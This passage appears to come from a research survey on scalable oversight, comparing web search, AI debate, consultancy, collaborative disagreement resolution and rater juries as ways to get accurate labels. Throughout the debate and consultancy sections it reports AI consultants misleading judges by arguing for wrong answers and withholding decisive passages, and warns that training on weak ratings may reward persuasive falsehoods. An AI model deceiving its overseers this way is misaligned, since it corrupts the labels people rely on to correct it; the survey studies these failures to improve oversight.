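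This helps reconcile the results with those of Resnick and colleagues, who measured correlation. A shift that affects every article equally doesn't change correlation. If searching moved all the ratings one point towards "not misleading", more false articles would pass, but the correlation with the journalists would stay the same. Such a shift cannot be the whole explanation, because the searchers' correlation with the journalists went up. Resnick and colleagues told people to look for challenging as well as supporting evidence, required a link, and screened their raters, any of which may have made the searches more useful.

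*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller study, suggests the opposite of what Aslett and colleagues found. Its 104 participants rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching online, and the average score for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Since these ratings cover only misleading videos, they cannot show whether searching made people better at telling true from false or just more sceptical. The topic doesn't explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues also tested COVID-19 stories.

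### Where searching did not replace expertise

News articles describe events that other people may have reported, whereas specialists wrote the questions in GPQA (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) to be hard to answer with a search engine. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs scored 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and non-experts scored 34%. The non-experts were not ordinary lay raters. They were PhD candidates in other fields with an incentive to do well, according to From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*. They could also use the web without restriction for half an hour or more, according to the benchmark site Steel.dev.

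Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If we assume that people either know an answer or guess at random, a score of 34% means that the non-experts knew or found the answer to about 12% of the questions. The same calculation gives 53% for the experts. The experts' raw score rises to 74% if we discount the mistakes they recognised afterwards.

GPQA shows that intelligent, motivated people with plenty of time and the whole web still fail to answer some questions correctly. Its figures do not show how lay raters would do on ordinary scientific claims, because GPQA deliberately sought questions that non-experts would fail. Answering a question from scratch is also harder than checking an answer that comes with an explanation.

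AI models have since passed both groups. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially difficult questions. Experts scored 81.3% on the same subset, according to LabIndex, another benchmark site. Vals AI, which tests models independently, no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new releases because scores have levelled off near the top. A non-expert who checked such a model by comparing its answers with their own would reject most of its correct ones.

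### Looking up and working out

The most likely reason searching helped with news and barely helped with GPQA is that raters can look up many news claims but have to work out the answers to many GPQA questions. A rater can look up a claim if searching its own words leads to a reliable source that states the answer in terms they understand. To work out an answer, the rater has to combine several facts or know which fact applies.

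Allen and colleagues use a claim of the first kind, whether the maximum depth of the Pacific Ocean is 34,000 or 36,000 feet, to illustrate difficulty. Few people could answer from memory, and the participants in that experiment were not supposed to search. With a search engine, though, a rater only has to type in the claim and compare two numbers, so an oceanographer would have almost no advantage.

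For the second kind, suppose a model tells a healthy woman whose brother has cystic fibrosis that she has a 50% chance of carrying the faulty gene. The disease appears in people who inherit a faulty copy from each parent, so both of her parents must normally be carriers. A lay rater who searches will soon find a trustworthy medical page stating that each child of two carriers has a 50% chance of being a carrier. The page is correct, but the claim is wrong because the woman is known not to have the disease. Of the four equally likely combinations of genes a child can inherit, one causes the disease, two make the child a healthy carrier, and one leaves the child without the faulty gene. Her health rules out the first, and two of the remaining three make her a carrier, so her chance is two in three.

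Better search results for the same query would be enough in the "engineered famine" case, but they would not help here, just as they would not help the lay rater who misread the INR page. The two failures look the same in the labels because both raters accept a false claim after finding a page that seems to support it.

The boundary also depends on who is searching. From the New World argues that GPQA tests the retrieval of obscure information more than reasoning, and some of its questions may depend on a fact that a specialist would know how to find. Similarly, a genetic counsellor checking the cystic fibrosis claim could search for the carrier risk of a patient's healthy sibling and quickly find the figure of two in three. The lay rater has the same search engine but does not know that the woman's good health affects her carrier risk.

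None of these experiments gave the same raters both kinds of claims, so the distinction is an explanation of their results that they did not test. The news studies pooled many people's ratings and compared them with professional opinion, while GPQA scored people against an answer key. A direct test would sort the claims in advance by whether a reliable page states the answer, then compare lay raters with and without search on each kind. Another group could receive one sentence of expert help, such as "she is healthy, so one of the four combinations is impossible". If that sentence were enough, it would show that the lay raters hadn't known which fact mattered, rather than that they couldn't follow the reasoning.

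## When does hearing a debate help a rater find the true answer?

The lay rater in the cystic fibrosis example found a reliable page and still accepted a false claim, because nobody pointed out that the page did not fit the woman's case. In a debate, an AI system has the job of pointing out such a mismatch and wins by doing it well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

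### How a debate works

In a debate, two AI systems read the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the healthy woman whose brother has cystic fibrosis. The first quotes the medical page and argues that her chance of having the faulty gene is 50%. The second replies that the page also counts children with the disease, and that leaving them out makes her chance two in three. The first then says that some people with two faulty copies have symptoms too mild to notice, so her good health rules nothing out. The second answers that a woman with two faulty copies has the faulty gene, so this possibility could only raise her chance above two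 in three. A judge who knows no genetics can follow the exchange because each step only requires counting.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues state as an assumption, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to give the correct answer and defend it honestly. The researchers add that experiments are needed to find out whether it is true in a given setting.

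Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to think that short debates can settle very large questions. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. With perfect debaters and a judge who makes short calculations reliably, debates can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single system instead gives an answer and a proof for the judge to check, the method can only solve problems in NP, a class that most computer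 scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real debaters and judges make mistakes.

A debate can also fail because the judge cannot check a decisive statement. The debater arguing for 50% could have invented a study of patients' sisters, and the opponent could only have replied that no such study exists. Irving and colleagues therefore require any evidence the debaters reveal to be genuine. They point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that even with genuine evidence, misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to defeat the correct answer.

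### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Most early experiments used questions about long stories. Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. The debaters read the story, but the judge saw little or none of it.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one human-written argument for each answer and found no gain in accuracy. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they then hired professional writers to add a round of counter-arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a trial group, had up to five minutes with the story for each judgement. They also saw quotations the writers had picked out, with or without the arguments. They chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time with the quotations alone and 72.2% with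 the arguments and counter-arguments as well, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, showed the judge only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The judge first stated how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then the judge and debaters took turns until the judge ended the debate. Each statement could have up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted to show that it was genuine.

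The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives both answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who continues for two rounds and ends up 90% confident in one answer scores about −0.25 if that answer is right and −3.4 if it is wrong. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping when they would learn little from another round.

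Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge still sees both answers but talks to only one expert. The researchers assign this consultant to argue for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge gets the same amount of text as in a debate.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with newer AI debaters. The table gives the share of questions that human judges answered correctly.

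| Experiment | Who argued | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | 72.2% | Not tested | 74.8% (with quotations and the story) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% (without the story) |

In Michael and colleagues' study, most of the people arguing were members of a university debate team. Judges who heard their debates came fairly close to the estimated accuracy ceiling of 92.5%, which is below 100% because some questions have doubtful answers. The gap between debate and consultancy is less certain than it looks, because it only just reached statistical significance and the researchers added consultancy several months into the project, when some of the participants had changed.

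Debate gave no such gain with GPT-4 because it debated poorly and, as a consultant, was seldom convincing enough to need an opponent. As a debater, it quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

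Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. Human judges then chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Letting people question the debaters made no difference.

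In both studies, consultancies usually failed because a consultant arguing for the wrong answer withheld the decisive passage from the judge. This contributed to 52% of the mistaken consultancies in Michael and colleagues' study and 74% in Khan and colleagues' study. Debates more often failed because the honest debater did not use the best evidence. Some judges also ended debates too soon, and a quarter of the mistaken debates that Michael and colleagues analysed had ended after one round, before either side could answer the other.

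### When the judge can see the evidence

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same material as the debaters. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four AI models as judges. When only the debaters could read an article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than with consultancy or unaided. But all the judges did best when they read the article themselves.

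On text-only questions with no hidden article, which covered mathematics, logic and science, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 gained slightly from the debates, and Gemini 1.0 Pro had no statistically significant gain. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

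Khan and colleagues had also tried debates without a hidden text. When GPT-4 judged its own debates, it did better than with ordinary prompting on only one of ten benchmarks. Claude 2, a weaker model, did no better on a broad test of knowledge when it judged GPT-4's debates.

The most likely explanation is that the benefit in the story experiments came more from the evidence than from the arguments about it. Khan and colleagues tested this more directly with an AI judge by removing either the quotations or the arguments. The judge did best with quotations alone, worse with both, and worst with arguments alone, because free text made it easier for the debater arguing for the wrong answer to mislead the judge. Human judges seem to have relied on quotations too. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 13 said they mostly used the quotations to decide.

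The same explanation fits the results of Parrish and colleagues. Their judges could look at the story, and in the comparison condition they already had the best quotations, so the arguments could add little evidence.

A rater who lacks a source should get the source, if it is short enough to read. Debate becomes more useful when the source is too long. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average and were right 84% of the time. The two debaters in effect searched the story for passages on both sides of the question. Khan and colleagues leave open whether this would work for a scientific question, where the evidence may be spread over a whole literature and the debaters may know things they cannot quote.

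The results on questions with nothing hidden are less conclusive because the judges were AI models, which Kenton and colleagues suspect have had much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. People may be better judges. In Khan and colleagues' story experiments, human judges were right 88% of the time and the best AI judge 76%. The debaters also had not been trained to win debates, although training was the purpose of the original proposal.

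### Claims on which people already have a view

Raters usually have opinions about medical and political claims before they judge them, unlike claims about obscure science fiction stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, including one that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. They judged a claim true or false, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and judged it again. The AI systems had reference sources to cite.

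| Participants | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for people with mainstream views, at about 15 percentage points. For the sceptical group it was about five points, which could be due to chance. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy differed because consultancy made the mainstream participants less accurate and the sceptical ones more accurate.

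For the mainstream group, debate and consultancy each corrected a wrong first answer in about 15% of sessions, but consultancy turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Participants in this group who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when a consultant argued against it. An opposing debater would have given them a reason not to switch.

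The experiment gives less evidence about whether debate can overcome a strong false belief, because the groups reflect people's general outlook on COVID-19 and both started out almost equally accurate on these claims. Participants' confidence in their first answer is more informative. Those who were confident and wrong changed their minds in only a third of debates, compared with 42% of consultancies, although the difference could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues, who also recorded what judges believed beforehand, likewise found that debate improved people's accuracy and consultancy did not.

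### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Much of debate's apparent success comes from outperforming consultancy, which is easy to do because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. That makes it far less reliable than most AI models on most questions. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and that a clear improvement on the judge's own answer would be stronger evidence for debate.

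Michael and colleagues deliberately chose the comparison as a worst case of training on human ratings. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training rewards a model for sounding right, and it may learn to defend false answers as skilfully as true ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. These are good reasons to test a single adviser, but they don't justify making that adviser wrong half the time in order to find out how raters would do with today's models.

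A fairer comparison for debate is *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is correct. Kenton and colleagues compared it with *open debate*, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other has to argue against it. On the questions in mathematics, logic and science, the model chose the correct answer 84% of the time. Judges in open consultancies usually accepted the consultant's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In open debates they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. Overall, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either procedure, and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

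Equal overall accuracy can hide different mistakes, as with the lenient and strict raters. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers and 80 are correct.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 4 | 12 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 17% | 11% |

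A developer who mainly wants to avoid accepting false answers would choose debate here, while one who wants to keep as many good answers as possible would choose consultancy. So the objection weakens the claim that debate makes judges more accurate in general, but not the claim that it makes them less likely to accept whatever a model tells them. It also doesn't affect Rahman and colleagues' finding that people were more accurate after a debate than before it.

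### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used open consultancy as their baseline and hid nothing from the judge. In the debates, one AI system, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, may agree or disagree. A weaker AI model then judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check.

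Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, in a sample of cases it judged correctly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
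|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's points as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's objection without testing it. Because these two conditions held or failed together in every pairing, the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The result also depends on the judge's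 prompt, since a simpler one halved the gain in the first row to 7.3 points.

The judges who benefited did so mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Their false acceptance rate fell by seven to ten percentage points, while their false rejection rate hardly changed. This is better than the result in the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, where judges also rejected more right answers, possibly because Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a solution. A debater who has to oppose every answer will also attack the correct ones, so the judge has to work out which attacks are sincere.

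Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique could therefore replace the full debate for labelling, at a lower cost.

It is less clear how far this applies to factual claims and human raters. An AI judge can test a critic's objection to a program by tracing the program on a particular input. A lay rater can similarly check the arithmetic in the warfarin answer, but if the critic says that a trial had a flawed control group, the rater may need training to check whether the flaw matters. The rater might then take the critic's word for it, as the two unsuccessful judges did.

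Even successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so a developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly and obtained labels of about the same quality. The judge is useful if the critic might be dishonest, which Elasky and colleagues did not test, or if nobody knows in advance whether the critic is better than the judge.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

A debater who has to defend a fixed answer cannot concede, even after seeing that the answer is wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose an alternative based on human mediation. Two AI consultants answer a question independently. If they disagree, they look for the *crux*, the premise or step that causes their disagreement. After each exchange, each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five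 turns, and a weaker AI judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

The answer to the cystic fibrosis question depends on whether the 50% figure still applies to someone known to be healthy. A consultant that had started with 50% could accept the correction, whereas the same system in a debate would have to find another argument for 50%.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 hard questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA. They chose questions that exactly one of the two consultants initially answered correctly. In *double consultancy*, the judge read a case from each consultant, with no exchange between them.

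| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Disagreement resolution averaged 62.1% across both pairs, and debate averaged 49.2%. One of the two original answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. These very weak judges therefore learned the two candidate answers from the debates, but the debates barely helped them choose. Independent advice worked better than debate, averaging 57.0%, and for the first pair it also beat collaboration.

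The collaborative method's results depend almost entirely on the consultants. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. If both consultants settle on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", such a judge will almost never catch it. Huang and colleagues' auditors had the same problem with mistakes that nobody disputed. The collaborative method beat debate only when the judge was weak. Stronger judges did about three points better with debates, probably because they could follow the arguments well enough to learn from the disagreement.

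A developer who accepted the better consultant's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with either procedure. But the developer would need to know which consultant was better, which this experiment determined from the answer key. The consultant would also have to report what it believes. Jiang and colleagues assume honest consultants, and expect debate and disagreement resolution to be similarly vulnerable to dishonest ones. Debate may have one advantage if consultants are dishonest, because an opponent still gains by objecting, whereas two collaborators can end the discussion by agreeing.

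## When do more raters, or more varied raters, give better labels?

In most debate experiments, a single judge decides, but developers who collect labels usually ask several raters about each claim and take the majority, hoping the raters' mistakes will cancel out.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this hope is justified. His *jury theorem* applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, when every member has the same chance of being right and their errors are independent. If that chance is above 50%, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and a very large group is almost certain to be right. If it is below 50%, adding members makes the majority less reliable, as with the one-in-25 sentence in the warfarin answer.

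Take five raters who are each right 75% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.896

If five raters are each right 75% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With eleven such raters, that rises to about 97%. But if five independent raters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 31.7% of the time.

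The online raters in the Google DeepMind study gained much less from voting. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings for each sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. Voting therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, compared with the nearly three fifths that the theorem predicts for five raters. Ties explain part of the gap, because the researchers counted them as "inaccurate", and six independent raters would tie on about 13% of claims. Shared errors and uneven difficulty probably explain much of the rest.

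### Shared errors and uneven difficulty

Raters can make the same mistakes without meeting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes are usually correlated because they have common causes, such as shared evidence, ways of thinking or working conditions. For example, two raters who run the same search may be misled by the same page, even if neither sees the other's vote.

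Uneven difficulty also makes raters' errors cluster on the same claims. If one rater gets a claim wrong, the claim is probably hard, so the next rater is more likely to get it wrong too. The table shows two invented sets of claims on which a single rater is right 75% of the time.

| | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A: raters are right 95% of the time on half the claims and 55% on the other half | 75% | 79.6% | about 92% |
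| Set B: raters are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the claims and 15% on the rest | 75% | 79.8% | 80% |

With five raters, both sets give almost the same result, which is close to what Jain and colleagues found. Adding raters would eventually produce correct labels for nearly all the hard claims in set A, because those claims are difficult but don't mislead most people. It wouldn't help with the fifth of claims in set B that do mislead most people.

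Later versions of the jury theorem allow for misleading questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which a group's reliability, as the group grows, approaches the share of questions that a typical member is more likely to get right than wrong, plus half the share on which the odds are exactly even. For set B, that limit is 80%.

The two averages Jain and colleagues report cannot show which set their claims resemble. A developer could find out by collecting several dozen ratings on a sample of claims with gold labels. If the majority settles on the wrong label for a substantial share of them, the claims resemble set B.

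### The effective number of raters

Researchers often summarize correlated errors as an *effective number of raters*,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two raters' errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same claims.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each rater's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. A correlation of r between the errors raises this to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, the same variance as a smaller number of independent raters would give. That effective number stays below 1/r, however many raters join. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand raters gives about the same variance as averaging two independent ones.

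Several papers measure this correlation for juries of AI raters. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries by asking one model several times which of two AI answers was better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, took true factual claims, changed a number or a name in each, and asked three small models from different families to spot the false ones from memory.

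| Jury | Error correlation | Votes | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, repeated (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | 5 | 1.02–1.05 |
| One MiniMax model, repeated (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66–0.71 | 5 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Three families, changed numbers (Zhou and Lin) | 0.40 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Three families, changed names (Zhou and Lin) | 0.37 | 3 | 1.7 |

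Asking the same model again barely helps. Taking five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model from 46.3% to 48.2%. When Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of such juries on this test by assuming the votes were independent, their predictions were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation between votes cut the error to 0.8 points.

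Mixing model families helped less than one might hope. The correlations in the last three rows are lower, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries still did worse than independent voting would predict. In Kohli's experiment, the majority vote of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. On two other datasets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points, because equal votes let weaker models outvote it. The last four of the nine models added only about 0.2 effective votes.

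Kohli's gold labels are the majority answers of 100 people, so on ambiguous sentences, some of the jury's correlated "errors" may be a shared but defensible reading. This is less of a concern for Zhou and Lin, who put the errors into the claims themselves. When a number had been changed, all three of their AI raters accepted the same false claim about three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When a name had been changed, they did so 18 times as often. The second ratio can be so high because raters who each make few errors would rarely all make the same one by chance. If each independently missed one altered claim in ten, all three would miss the same claim only once in a thousand.

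Zhou and Lin then gave the same three raters a reference passage known to settle the claim, and the raters no longer unanimously accepted any false claims. Using a mixture of models had not achieved this. The test was a best case, since a real search may not find the passage. With weaker search results, the raters still accepted fewer false claims, but they also accepted fewer true ones.

Even a rater of a different design may repeat the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied AI systems that grade essays, chatbot replies and exam answers. One of them, Jev, is a classifier that returns probabilities without generating text. Ordinary language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident mistakes, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Human graders had disagreed about most of the items behind these mistakes,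 so some may be matters of opinion, but the models still tended to give the same answers as each other. No jury of raters was significantly more accurate than the best single rater.

The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often more than half of the raters are wrong about the same claim, and the effective number of raters does not determine this. The error correlation is 0.21 in set A and 0.48 in set B, so five raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent raters in set A and 1.7 in set B, yet their majorities are almost equally accurate.

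### Voting and discussion after a debate

A debate might help with misleading claims by raising more raters' chance of being right above 50% before they vote. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and pictures of black holes. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and about half were wrong. They then chose between two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again without consulting other sources. The researchers analysed 507 human decisions across five versions of the procedure, including one that used consultancy.

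| What people did | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
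| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Only the improvements in the second row and the two voting rows were statistically significant. The headline rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was measured on 92 of the 507 decisions. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. People whose general belief was wrong improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more often than right.

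The result is encouraging, but the 92 people started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, so some of their improvement may be because their starting score was low by chance. Their final score is also not clearly better than the 50% they would get by guessing. Consultancy clearly raised people's average confidence, from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

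Carro and colleagues calculated the voting results after the experiment, without having any groups vote. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and compared each group's majority answer before and after the debate. The groups' accuracy rose by 19 points, while the accuracy of the 216 individuals in them rose by 13. The jury theorem explains the difference. Taking the majority lowered the score before the debate, when people in these experiments were right slightly less than half the time, and raised it afterwards, when they were right more than half the time.

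Voting therefore improved the final labels less than the 19 points suggest. A majority was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as individuals waiting to discuss their debate (63.0%). Weighting votes by confidence corrected two more of the 72 groups, too few to recommend it. The idea is still reasonable, since the quarter or so of answers given with the most confidence were right 75% of the time.

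After three to ten minutes of discussion with a neutral coordinator, groups of two to four people were more confident but not measurably more accurate. They had all read the same debate, so they may have had little to tell one another.

### AI panels that discuss

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI panels, using prompts to plant the false general belief in some members and the true one in others. The uniform panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the varied panels drew on five models, each with an assigned demographic identity. After the debate, the members discussed it for three rounds and answered again. The last two columns cover members who were in the minority when the discussion began.

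| Panel | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after | Members with the true belief who gave up a right answer | Members with the false belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 50.5% | 50.0% | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven, uniform | 50.9% | 48.1% | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three, varied | 59.5% | 63.1% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, varied | 58.3% | 64.3% | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion improved accuracy only in the varied panels, and the improvement was statistically significant only for panels of seven. In uniform panels, the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, whether or not its own was right. Requiring three identical models to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

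This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's point that members of a varied group have more to gain from discussion because each has information or ways of reasoning that the others lack. Three copies of one model have the same information, so discussion gives them nothing new.

However, the experiment cannot show which kind of variety helped, because the models and the demographic identities changed together. The varied panels were also about ten points more accurate before the debate, so some of their members may have been better at resisting a planted belief. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with varied panels either, so the same five models might have done as well by voting without a discussion.

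### Estimating each rater's reliability

A simple majority vote gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's reliability without gold labels. Their method first treats the majority labels as correct. It then calculates how often each rater accepts claims that seem accurate and claims that seem inaccurate, and from these rates, how likely each claim is to be accurate. These probabilities give better estimates of the raters' reliability, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

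The lenient rater from the first section accepted every accurate claim and 80% of inaccurate ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is accurate by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. The strict rater rejected 17.5% of accurate claims and 90% of inaccurate ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds by 0.175/0.9, or 0.19. If half of all claims are accurate, and two lenient raters accept a claim that a strict one rejects, the odds that it is accurate are 1.25 × 1.25 × 0.19, or about 0.3 to 1, which is a probability of 23%. A majority vote would accept the claim, but Dawid and Skene's method would reject it.

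The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent, given whether the claim is accurate. If most raters make the same mistake, the method starts from the wrong label and treats the one who got it right as less reliable. In Kohli's experiments, this method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had with independent errors, even with access to the correct answers. Weighting works well when some raters are careless and others are not, but it can't make up for knowledge that the whole panel lacks.

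### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can choose an informed minority's answer over the majority's. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

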